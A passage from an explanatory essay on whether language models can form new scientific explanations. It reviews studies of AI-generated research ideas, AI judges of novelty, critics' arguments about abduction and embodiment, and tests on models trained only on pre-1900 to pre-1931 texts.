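It is harder to settle whether Claude found it unaided. Mestre doubts that agents could have found such rare systems so quickly without help, and he fears that Anthropic used his conversations to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. The record of the agents' work partly supports the company, because it shows an agent finding the repeats while reading the DNA. Yoon and colleagues also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.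 Both pieces of evidence come from Anthropic, and neither rules out that something in training made the agents more likely to look in the right place. Mestre grants that coincidences happen and that many people in the field do similar work.

A useful test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre began sharing his findings. If no such model is good enough, outsiders could at least check whether the current model can describe the repeats without a database to search.

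### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

Like the announcements in mathematics, these results do not show how often the systems fail. Controlled studies of research ideas give a better estimate, although most do not test the ideas.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared research ideas from a language model with ideas from human experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. Reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10, and the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ones. Reviewers also found the AI ideas more exciting, but saw no significant difference in feasibility, likely effectiveness or overall quality.

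The difference in novelty was statistically significant but modest. Scores varied so much that, if they followed bell curves, a randomly chosen score for an AI idea would be higher than one for a human idea about five times in eight.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested how well the ideas worked in practice. The researchers randomly assigned ideas to 43 experts, each of whom spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on it. New reviewers then judged the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, so the AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas moved ahead on several measures. The first study's reviewers had evidently mistaken some ideas that sounded new for ideas worth pursuing. Both studies covered one field and used models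 from 2024, and the second included few ideas, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is now.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study. The researchers used a language model to extract the puzzle and the proposed hypotheses from each of 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Twenty-six models then proposed their own hypotheses, given only the puzzle and its background. The researchers sent each paper's authors five of the models' hypotheses and asked them to rate how novel, feasible and probable they were, and how willing they would be to adopt them. In total, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

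Models that did not reason before answering, even those from different companies, tended to produce similar hypotheses. Reasoning models produced a wider range, but the study could not establish whether it was wider than the range people produce.

Hardly any of the models' hypotheses were null hypotheses, such as "this drug has no effect on memory". The paper's summary says that no model proposed one spontaneously, but its detailed results show only that every model did so less often than people. Bao and colleagues blame the training data, because journals seldom publish negative results and scientists leave many failed experiments unreported. Gottweis and colleagues list the same gap among Co-Scientist's limitations. The task may also discourage null hypotheses, since a claim that one thing does not affect another rarely solves a puzzle, though the human authors proposed more of them when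 faced with the same puzzles.

The scientists were not neutral either, as they were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own and gave a hypothesis's probability more than twice as much weight as its novelty. They could therefore have given a low score to a correct idea that departed sharply from their own thinking, and nobody tested the hypotheses to see which were right. The study included no models newer than 2025, so its results may not hold for the systems of late 2026.

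### Machines as judges of ideas

Co-Scientist relies on a language model to choose between hypotheses, so it matters how well language models can do so. Bao and colleagues had three of them rate the same ideas that the scientists had rated. The correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, so the models' ratings accounted for at most about 12 per cent of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models scored nearly every idea slightly above the middle of the scale.

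The researchers also took pairs of ideas that one scientist had rated differently for novelty and checked whether each judge preferred the same one:

| Judge | Scoring each idea separately (%) | Comparing the two directly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43 | 61 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 53 |

A judge that scores two ideas separately often gives both the same score, which never matches the scientist's preference, so it can do worse than a coin toss. Co-Scientist's tournament compares ideas directly, so the right-hand column is more relevant. The best figure in that column is 61 per cent, the same as the rate at which two human referees agreed about a pair of conference papers, although that was a different task. Bao and colleagues warn that rewording the question without altering its meaning changed the results of the models' direct comparisons.

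Training on the scientists' ratings helped a fairly small model judge novelty, and it then agreed with biologists 69 per cent of the time. However, the model learned what scientists like, and Si and his colleagues found that an appealing idea can disappoint when someone carries it out.

### Agents that do the whole project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and let them carry each project from question to result. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the two papers judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a similar outcome.

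The agents had an advantage over Co-Scientist because AI research takes place on computers, so they could run every experiment themselves. This evidently did not make up for poor judgement about which experiments to run and what the results meant. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach, as the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study did.

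### Fit and mechanism

A hypothesis can pass its test and still be the wrong explanation. *ИИ научился самостоятельно создавать научные модели* summarises an essay on this problem by researchers at the ELLIS Institute and the University of Tübingen in Germany, published on Anthropic's blog in November 2026. The researchers divide scientific modelling into building a model, adjusting its parameters to fit the data and interpreting the result. AI has made the most progress in adjusting parameters and the least in interpreting results.

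Their example is the model of nerve impulses that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley developed in the early 1950s. A nerve cell fires when channels in its membrane open and let charged atoms through. Hodgkin and Huxley found that they could reproduce the flow of potassium only if one variable, *n*, entered the equation to the fourth power:

conductance = maximum conductance × *n*⁴

Hodgkin and Huxley supposed that several charged particles had to move before a channel could open. If each of four particles is in the right position with probability *n*, and they move independently, then all four are in position with probability *n*⁴. This explains why potassium starts to flow only after a delay. When *n* is 0.39, *n*⁴ is still only 0.02, and when *n* is 0.95, *n*⁴ is 0.81.

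A channel with a single gate that had to pass through four stages, at suitable speeds, would produce exactly the same curve, so no measurement of the flow could show which account was right. Hodgkin and Huxley warned in 1952 that the success of their equations was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. Decades later, biologists found that a related potassium channel does consist of four identical parts around a central pore.

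Hodgkin and Huxley's guess about sodium did less well. Their formula for the sodium channel also fits the data, but it treats the channel's opening and inactivation (shutting off) as independent processes. Later experiments showed that inactivation depends on opening.

Fitting such a model once took weeks. With Cambridge University's computer out of action, Huxley spent more than three weeks working through the equations on a mechanical calculator. A neural network can now do this kind of work in hours by amortised inference, after training on about 100,000 simulations. It returns a range of plausible settings instead of a single best one, which is useful because settings that fit the existing data equally well may predict different results in a new experiment.

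The Tübingen researchers propose treating the equations in the same way. An agent would write several models, simulate each one, compare it with the data and revise it, favoring simpler models. It would keep every model that fits, not only the best. If all the surviving models predict the same response to an intervention, such as blocking a channel, scientists can trust that prediction without knowing which model is right. If the predictions differ, that intervention is the next experiment to run.

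ART is at that stage. One would expect large amounts of RNA from the repeats whether the RNAs guide the enzyme, the enzyme copies them into DNA, or the RNAs do something that does not involve the enzyme. Disabling the enzyme and observing the effect on the infection could help to separate the third possibility from the other two.

Language-model agents already build scientific models, but researchers have tested them mostly on problems with known answers. The Tübingen researchers see too little evidence so far that such agents can explain fundamentally new phenomena.

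## Arguments that language models cannot form new explanations

Some critics think that machines that work like language models will never explain fundamentally new phenomena, because they lack something essential. The critics disagree about whether the missing element is a theory of abduction, a connection to truth, physical experience, or consequences for being wrong.

### Neither deduction nor induction

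The broadest argument is older than ChatGPT. Erik Larson, in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Human-level intelligence requires abduction.
2. Abduction is not deduction, induction or any combination of them.
3. AI systems perform only deduction and induction, and nobody knows how to program abduction.
4. Therefore computers do not have human-level intelligence, and nobody knows how to give it to them.

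Larson associates older, rule-based AI with deduction and deep learning with induction, according to The Wire Science's review. This leaves out abductive logic programming and Bayesian networks, which were designed to find explanations. In *Abductive inference*, he told TechTalks that abductive logic programming was a variant of deduction and Bayesian networks a variant of induction. His book calls such methods "abduction in name only". Dembski agrees in *Review of Erik Larson’s THE MYTH OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* that such hybrids cannot reconstruct abduction.

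This reply confuses an inference with the steps a computer takes to carry it out. The logic program that identified the sprinkler as the cause of the wet grass applied its rules deductively, but a new fact could overturn its conclusion, so the inference as a whole was not deduction. Similarly, calculating a posterior is ordinary arithmetic, but the result is an inference from an effect to its probable cause. Even Floridi and colleagues, who deny that language models perform abduction, accept that a Bayesian network "effectively" infers the best explanation when it finds the most probable diagnosis.

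Larson's argument is stronger when it concerns generating hypotheses. People wrote the hypothesis spaces for those programs, and no one yet has a general theory of how to think of a relevant explanation. But a machine can acquire an ability that nobody knows how to program. No one wrote down rules for discovering proofs, yet language models now write long deductions that Lean's kernel accepts. They learned to do so from examples and rewards, which is a form of induction, so inductive training can produce reasoning that is not inductive. A model that learned by induction might therefore still be able to perform abduction.

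### The form of an explanation

Floridi and colleagues, writing in December 2025, made a narrower argument about language models that predict tokens:

1. A language model writes likely continuations of a text, based on correlations in what people have written.
2. Nothing in this process represents truth, connects words to things or checks the answer.
3. Real abductive reasoning requires these.
4. Therefore language models reproduce the form of abduction without performing it.

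In one example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, then concludes that "based on your description" the battery is the most likely cause. But nothing in the user's description favours the battery. The model chooses one cause because people often end such answers that way. Floridi and colleagues call a related fault "over-abduction", which means offering an explanation when the evidence doesn't justify one. GPT-4 did this in Abe and colleagues' test, where it never rejected both options.

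They answer five objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Language models infer nothing, so comparing them with abduction is misguided. | The comparison is about their output, which resembles abduction because they learned from human explanations. |
| Models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests. | They may have seen many similar problems, and they can fail when somebody changes the format. |
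| Abduction needs causal common sense, which models lack. | Text describes so many causes and effects that a model can often imitate causal reasoning. It can go from smoke to fire without experience of either. |
| Models' explanations are often incoherent, so the analysis is too generous. | This depends on the model and the prompt, and the imitation improves as models do. |
| The argument covers only models that predict tokens. | Leading models still do, even when they reason before answering. If abduction required an added "abduction engine", that would confirm the argument. |

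The first, third and fourth objections come from people with an even lower opinion of language models, so only the second and fifth could undermine the conclusion.

The reply that models pass reasoning tests by matching patterns is reasonable for professional exams, which resemble thousands of published questions. It is much less convincing for the Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved, because no solution existed for it to learn. Even if Astra recombined patterns from other proofs, human mathematicians do that too. And if critics count every success as pattern-matching and every failure as a lack of understanding, no result could count against their argument. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that enthusiasts also make claims nobody can refute when they say a model has produced new science, because outsiders cannot search its training data to check whether the result is new.

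The reply about token prediction also proves less than it seems to, because the fact that a model outputs one token at a time doesn't show how it calculates each token's probability. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a middle position in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, arguing that models extrapolate from their training data in a direction set by the context. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) claims that tasks resembling invented languages provide evidence that models form abstractions based on meaning. Floridi and colleagues also write that new GPT models have added nothing extraordinary apart from scale and broader training data. This overlooks reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that work rather than answers people would be likely to write.

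Their strongest premise is that a model working alone cannot check its answer against the world. They grant that engineers can add a check, but say that this "only proves the point". Yet by their account, people check their ideas through new evidence, experiments, logical scrutiny and debate, most of which also depend on something outside the person's head. A chemist without a laboratory cannot test a hypothesis either. A fair comparison would give both the person and the model a laboratory, or give neither one.

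### Process and result

Floridi and colleagues ask whether it matters that a model reaches the same hypothesis as a person in a different way. They answer that it may matter for whether the hypothesis is justified, but perhaps not for its content.

This answer is sensible and settles part of the dispute. Peirce's modest conclusion is that there is reason to suspect a hypothesis. Who or what proposed the hypothesis doesn't matter, since anyone can see whether it would explain the surprising fact. Harman's stronger conclusion, that the hypothesis is true, depends on whether the reasoner weighed the alternatives properly. The demand for truth and checking therefore suits Harman's inference better than Peirce's. Floridi and colleagues write that language models "seem to perform at least weak abduction", meaning they generate hypotheses without strong commitment. This is hard to reconcile with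 their summary, which denies that the models do any abductive reasoning.

How a model reaches an answer also matters for predicting what it will do next. A model that has memorised a diagnosis and one that has worked it out may give the same answer, but the first will probably fail on a new disease. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a columnist's essay in Quanta Magazine, describes the science of AI reasoning as far from settled. Researchers can still learn something about a model's reasoning without understanding its internal workings, by setting problems where the obvious answer is wrong.

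Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, did this with small mathematical structures. In their simplest case, the model has to fill in a hidden set that lies between an input and an output, each with one element. The obvious choice is a hidden set with one element. The researchers then add some conditions:

- An operation on the hidden set must move at least one element.
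- Doing the operation twice must put everything back.
- The operation must leave alone the element linked to the input.
- The set may have no more than three elements.

The answer is a set of three, in which the operation swaps the two unlinked elements. One element is too few because it has to stay where it is, and with two, the second element has nothing to swap with.

Shi and colleagues tested fourteen models on 259 problems of this general kind. When the problems included the conditions, the models gave the obvious answer only once in 13,300 attempts. On one set of problems, three of the models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. These models can evidently depart from a familiar pattern and construct something else. But the researchers supplied both the conditions and the form of the answer, so the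 models did not have to detect without help that the obvious answer was inadequate, which a scientist usually has to do.

### A theory with almost no errors

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that a language model would not have noticed. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, takes Einstein's general theory of relativity as his example, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted the paper as a *Position* paper. His argument has four steps:

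1. Induction improves a theory by reducing the error in its predictions.
2. When Einstein began work, Newton's theory of gravity left almost no error to reduce.
3. Deduction could not supply the axioms of a new theory, because axioms are its starting points.
4. Therefore a system limited to induction and deduction could not have invented general relativity.

According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a known disease. He also thinks that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, but he denies that a language model could have come up with those assumptions. A model that had them might even avoid a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close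 to the right equations but rejected them, wrongly believing that they did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak and unchanging. Zahavy suggests that a program could find such a mistake by trying different subsets of the assumptions.

The error in Newton's theory was small, but a small error can still be significant. Mercury's orbit turned about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicted, less than a ten-millionth of the 538 million arcseconds the planet travels in its roughly 415 orbits per century. If astronomers knew the rate of turning to within 2 arcseconds per century, the discrepancy was more than 20 times their uncertainty, and a statistical method that accounted for that uncertainty would have detected it.

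Zahavy argues more convincingly that a system that reduces error would probably have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by adding the planet Vulcan, a much simpler change than a new geometry of space and time. This is plausible, but it does not distinguish machines from people, since the astronomer Leverrier also proposed Vulcan.

The first premise has a more basic problem. A language model's training error measures how badly it predicts text, not how badly a theory predicts the motion of planets. Developers usually stop training a model before people use it, and a search made with the finished model need not reduce any training error. People can ask it to look for contradictions between theories, or for coincidences that no theory explains. The search needs some way to compare ideas, but it can use their consistency or simplicity as well as how well they fit the data. Zahavy himself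 describes systems that invent variations of a hard problem and learn from them while trying to solve it. He objects that in chess and mathematics these variations follow fixed rules, whereas Einstein had to invent new rules. That may limit the hypotheses those systems can consider, but the limit has nothing to do with how accurate Newton's theory was.

At least two of Einstein's puzzles involved no failed prediction. One was that Newton's gravity acted instantly at any distance, while electromagnetism worked through fields, whose effects take time to travel. Zahavy agrees that this conflict motivated Einstein, and thinks an AI system could plausibly spot contradictions in the scientific literature as it would spot faulty code. He correctly treats finding a contradiction as deduction. But the contradiction can then prompt abduction, because Peirce's surprising fact does not have to be a measurement.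 A conflict between two successful theories is surprising, and it would be a matter of course if one of them were only an approximation.

The other puzzle was a coincidence. In Newton's theory, a body's gravitational mass, *m*_g, determines how strongly gravity pulls it, and its inertial mass, *m*_i, determines how strongly it resists acceleration. In a gravitational field of strength *g*, the body therefore accelerates at

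*a* = (*m*_g / *m*_i) × *g*

All bodies fall at the same rate only if their gravitational and inertial masses are always in the same proportion. By Einstein's time, experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory was consistent with the result but did not explain why two different properties should match so exactly. Einstein called the law that all bodies fall alike "uncommonly peculiar".

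Zahavy is therefore right that reducing errors in the data would not have been enough, but this does not rule out that a language model could succeed by looking for conflicts and coincidences. Experiments are needed to test whether such a model would have reached Einstein's idea. Researchers have begun to investigate such questions with models trained only on texts from before a discovery.

### Whether the reasoner needs a body

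Zahavy believes that Einstein found this explanation by imagining a physical experience. Einstein pictured a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When she releases objects, the floor accelerates towards them, so they all appear to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, as they would under gravity. Einstein inferred that, within a small region, acceleration and gravity are equivalent. This explained why inertial and gravitational mass are equal and led to the new prediction that gravity bends light.

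Zahavy argues that a language model cannot do what Magnani calls "manipulative abduction", or thinking through doing, because it knows physics only as words. As a remedy, he proposes world models, which are systems that simulate an environment. He distinguishes Google's Veo, which generates videos and shows an apple falling because apples usually fall in its training data, from Genie, which lets an agent act inside the simulation. With a more advanced version of Genie, an agent might cut the cable of a simulated lift and observe what happens inside.

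A body or a simulation could be useful, but the observation in Einstein's box doesn't require either. Simple algebra shows that if the floor accelerates upwards at *g*, it approaches every released object at *g*. The difficult step was to claim that acceleration and gravity are also equivalent for light and everything else in physics. A simulation learned from everyday videos would not show gravity bending light, because the effect is far too small to see, so the agent would still have to think of the idea itself.

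Yong Zheng-Xin raised a historical objection in a blog post replying to Zahavy. According to the summary in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026), Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by another route. He assumed that a massless particle of a certain kind carries gravity and derived most of the rest, without imagining anyone falling. This shows that the theory does not depend on such an experience, but not that anyone could have discovered it this way first, because Feynman used quantum field theory, which physicists developed after general relativity, and already knew which equations he wanted to reach.

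In a more general reply, *Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) accepts that physical experience can lead to a new explanation but denies that every scientific abduction needs it. It argues that the reasoner needs a representation that makes the relevant structure easy to find, which a diagram can provide. For example, a graph of a system's position against its speed contains no new data, but it can reveal a repeating cycle that is hard to see in a list of measurements over time.

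Farmer concentrates on "identity abduction", the inference that two apparently different structures are really the same. He counts an episode as identity abduction only if it meets four conditions:

- Nobody gave the reasoner the connection.
- The hypothesis states exactly which part of one structure corresponds to which part of the other.
- It has at least one consequence that somebody can check independently.
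- The check comes after the hypothesis.

His example is a model that could interpret images and text. It received a diagram about gravitational memory, the lasting change that gravitational waves leave behind. The model proposed that the central equations were equivalent to ones cosmologists use to map matter from the distorted images of distant galaxies, and then verified the idea.

Farmer describes a language model linking two sets of equations that people had already written. One real case of a system without a body forming a new explanation would refute the claim that such systems never can. But Farmer documented this case himself and presents it only as a sign of what is possible. He proposes a test called DAB-30, with blinded trials, false matches and independent checking, to find out whether models can make such links reliably. In Boden's terms, linking existing equations is combination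 rather than the kind of transformation that general relativity brought to physics.

Balani and Panda point out that Einstein's equivalence principle may be an identity abduction, because it treats inertial and gravitational mass as the same quantity. If so, the first step towards general relativity was closer to Farmer's example than one would guess from the finished theory.

Some defenders of embodiment may mean only that scientific concepts came from people with bodies. Farmer does not dispute this, since language models learn from what those people wrote. Zahavy also limits his proposal to the physical sciences and accepts that other strong convictions can guide a search, such as Kepler's almost religious belief that the sun belonged at the centre. Physical intuition therefore seems to be one of several useful ways to narrow the hypothesis space.

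### Planck and the cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda agree that embodiment is not the missing ingredient, but they still doubt that language models can make the leap. Their example is Max Planck's quantum hypothesis of 1900, which concerned the radiation from a hot body. Classical physics gave every mode of vibration the same average energy, *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. There is no limit to how many modes there are at high frequencies, so the total energy would be infinite, a result known as the ultraviolet catastrophe. Planck supposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* a new constant. The average energy of a mode is then

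*hν* / (e^(*hν*/*kT*) − 1)

This is 95 per cent of the classical value when *hν* is a tenth of *kT*, but only about 0.05 per cent when *hν* is ten times *kT*, so the total stays finite.

Planck called his step "an act of desperation". Balani and Panda build their argument on this:

1. A reasoner produces a genuinely new axiom only if keeping the old one becomes more costly as its errors grow.
2. When a language model runs with fixed weights, a wrong answer costs it no more than a right one.
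3. Therefore it cannot produce a genuinely new axiom.

They mean physical cost, such as energy. Their first condition is that the cost, *E*, increases with the size of the error, *ε* (∂*E*/∂*ε* > 0).

The history does not support the first premise well. The name "ultraviolet catastrophe" dates from 1911, and an infinite prediction was not Planck's immediate problem. In October 1900 he learned of new infrared measurements that disagreed with the formula he had been defending. He soon found a new formula that fitted them, and two months later he introduced units of energy to derive it. Planck therefore did have an error to reduce, between his old formula and the data, and the quantum hypothesis then explained why his new formula worked. Balani and Panda also count as a cost the years that Ludwig Boltzmann spent defending the existence of atoms against eminent opponents. But damage to a career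 is different from the energy that a computation uses, and neither example shows that such energy use is necessary.

They support the second premise with a theorem about entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the model's weights and settings are fixed, the text so far determines the entropy. They conclude that entropy cannot depend on whether the text poses a familiar problem or a new one. This does not follow, because the problem's novelty is also a property of the text, and a model could have higher entropy on new problems.

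Their evidence is stronger than the theorem. In a study by Ahmed Gamal Eldin, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered every familiar question correctly but only 17 per cent of the hardest ones. Its entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, barely changed, so it did not reflect the model's mistakes. But other measures of uncertainty can do better. In IBE-Eval, the amount of hedging was the best single predictor of which explanation was wrong.

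A system can also respond to mistakes even if the model feels no penalty. If an experiment contradicts a hypothesis, or a proof checker rejects a proof, an agent can keep searching, and each further attempt uses more energy. Balani and Panda might object that this energy penalty arises outside the model. But they want the penalty to create pressure to revise, and a simple instruction to try again after a failed test can do that. Deciding which assumption to revise is harder, and an energy penalty would not by itself determine which one to choose.

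They suggest building hardware that uses more energy as its prediction errors grow, then testing whether its hypotheses hold up better as problems become more complex. If the hardware only became better at judging its own confidence, they say, their argument would be weaker. They have not run the test.

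## Tests in which the known answer is withheld

Whether a language model could have found general relativity is partly an empirical question, but asking a current model won't settle it, because the model was trained on many accounts of the theory and can repeat one. Telling it to forget them doesn't work reliably. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a modern model told to behave as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date may still use later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model playing an astronomer in 1890 might never mention relativity but still advise against looking for the hypothetical planet Vulcan.

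Researchers have tried to withhold the known answer from models by training them on old texts, disguising famous discoveries or inventing problems that nobody has written about.

### General relativity from the texts of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) reports that he would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In his view, a system that succeeded would have artificial general intelligence, meaning all the cognitive abilities of people. He did not think current systems could do this. Antena 3's *Șeful Google DeepMind face o predicție terifiantă* (2026) reports him as saying that they solve only what already exists and generate no scientific hypotheses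 of this calibre.

A test of whether a model can produce the equivalence principle must use only text from before 1907, when Einstein published it. In June 1911 he used the principle to predict that the sun bends starlight. A model trained on everything up to the end of 1911 would have both papers in its training data. It would still have to conclude that gravity is a curvature of space and time, and find the equations for it, but it would already have the equivalence principle, the first of the ideas that Zahavy thinks a language model could not have produced.

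The language of the training texts matters too. Einstein wrote in German, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the mathematics he needed in French. The models that come closest to Hassabis's proposal learned from English text, so they may lack much of what was published before the cutoff date.

### Three models trained on old texts

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis aims most directly at the physics of Einstein's time. Its main model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text published before 1900. Hla trained it further on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning on what the model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, calls physics contradictions. Each prompt presents evidence that classical physics cannot explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the model must work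 out why its nineteenth-century physics fails. The card reports a score of 0.58 for this version on the project's physics test and recommends a later version as better. Hla also trained *GPT-1905*, a sister model whose training texts include Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons but stop just before special relativity.

Even a high score would be hard to interpret. The prompts pick out a few anomalies that physicists now know classical physics could not explain, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to find them among many puzzles that turned out not to matter. Judging the answers also requires knowledge of later physics, so the rewards can pass some of that knowledge to the model even if no modern text does.

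In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. Hassabis's test would not work on Talkie, because by 1930 people had been writing about general relativity for 15 years. Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on later inventions, including the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the abstract computing machine that Alan Turing described in 1936.

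Levine and colleagues have so far tried computer programming, which Talkie's texts could not have taught it. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text some Python functions as examples and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. These models did far worse than models trained on web pages, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, Talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The change is very small, but Talkie is unlikely to have remembered it from somebody else's program.

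*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Because that text predates Einstein's 1915 theory of general relativity, the model would suit a test of whether AI could arrive at the theory itself. The researchers tested how well the model kept to its period, but not whether it could discover anything.

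### How later knowledge gets in

Keeping modern knowledge out of a collection of old text is difficult. TypewriterLM correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an earlier version produced a description of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to series published over decades. The library catalogue dated each series by its first year, so volumes from long after the 1913 cutoff passed the filter. One such series was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

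Talkie has similar leaks. Levine and colleagues wrote a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but an early version of the model still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Old books can also contain modern introductions and footnotes. The most accurate software for transcribing scanned pages uses language models, which sometimes insert modern facts. One leaked encyclopaedia entry might spoil a test on relativity.

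Modern knowledge can also enter when a model is trained to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge Talkie's answers and to converse with it, and they acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically. After this training, a smaller version spoke in lists, like a web article. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern model wrote freely. They were stricter with TypewriterLM, whose example answers could use only words from a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and people then checked them.

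To detect leaks, researchers measure how surprising a model finds events from different years:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

A model should assign a lower probability, and therefore a higher surprise, to descriptions of events it has never read about. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Descriptions of later events may also be harder to predict for other reasons, such as unfamiliar vocabulary, so *Lüshi-1840* (2026) compares the surprise of a model of classical Chinese with that of a modern model on the same chronicles. On this measure, four modern models with no historical cutoff scored between 0.99 and 1.01, where 1 means no rise in surprise.

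Average surprise can be high even if a few later events have leaked into the training text, so Luo and colleagues also asked models directly about historical events. Under their strict rule, an answer had to give the right year and at least one correct fact that was not in the question. TypewriterLM passed on 6.2 per cent of 576 events before its cutoff and 0.1 per cent of 1,168 later ones, which is about one event. Because the model recalls so few events from before its cutoff, the test could miss most leaks. If it recalls leaked events as rarely as legitimate ones, one detected leak suggests about 16 in its training text.

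### Why failure by a small model proves little

Luo and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice science questions from primary and secondary school, on which guessing would get about 25 per cent right. The last column gives the share of events before its cutoff that each model, once trained to follow instructions, recalled under the strict rule.

| Model | Easier science questions (%) | Harder science questions (%) | Events recalled (%) |
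|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 5.6 |
| TypewriterLM | 43.3 | 27.9 | 6.2 |
| Talkie | 55.8 | 35.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 77.4 | 51.6 | not tested |

GPT-1900 did no better than chance on the harder questions, so there is no reason to expect it to revise the foundations of physics. Unfamiliar modern wording explains only part of the weakness. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the style of around 1800, GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM each gained about four percentage points.

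Bad transcription does more damage. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions made by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70 per cent. The researchers estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be a great improvement, but still far weaker than the ones that now prove theorems.

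A small model's failure would be only weak evidence that a more capable model would fail too. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a sufficiently capable language model could discover general relativity from old texts. A model as small as GPT-1900 might have a 1 per cent chance of succeeding if such a discovery is possible, and no chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, its failure would lower the probability that a capable model could succeed from 50 to 49.7 per cent. A success would be much more informative, provided that the answer had not leaked into the training data.

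### Famous discoveries in disguise

Another approach uses a modern model but hides which discovery the question is about. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment with an open 20-billion-parameter model. In each trial, the model was given two rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory.

One pair of explanations came from the search for the ether, the substance physicists once thought carried light. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the earth's motion through it and found none. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten just enough to cancel the effect, while Einstein offered a new theory. Another pair concerned supernovae that looked fainter than expected, either because an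 unknown "dark energy" was speeding up the expansion of the universe or because grey dust was dimming their light. The third concerned a strange diffraction pattern from a metal alloy, produced either by a new kind of ordered solid, a quasicrystal, or by several ordinary crystals grown together. The researchers added two invented cases as controls.

They presented every case in three forms. One kept the real names, another replaced them, and the third replaced them and also removed the statistics on how well each explanation fitted. The table converts their percentages into numbers of correct answers.

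| Case | Trials of each form | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 12 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Quasicrystal or ordinary crystals | 12 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Two invented cases | 24 | 20 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 60 | 52 (87%) | 29 (48%) | 32 (53%) |

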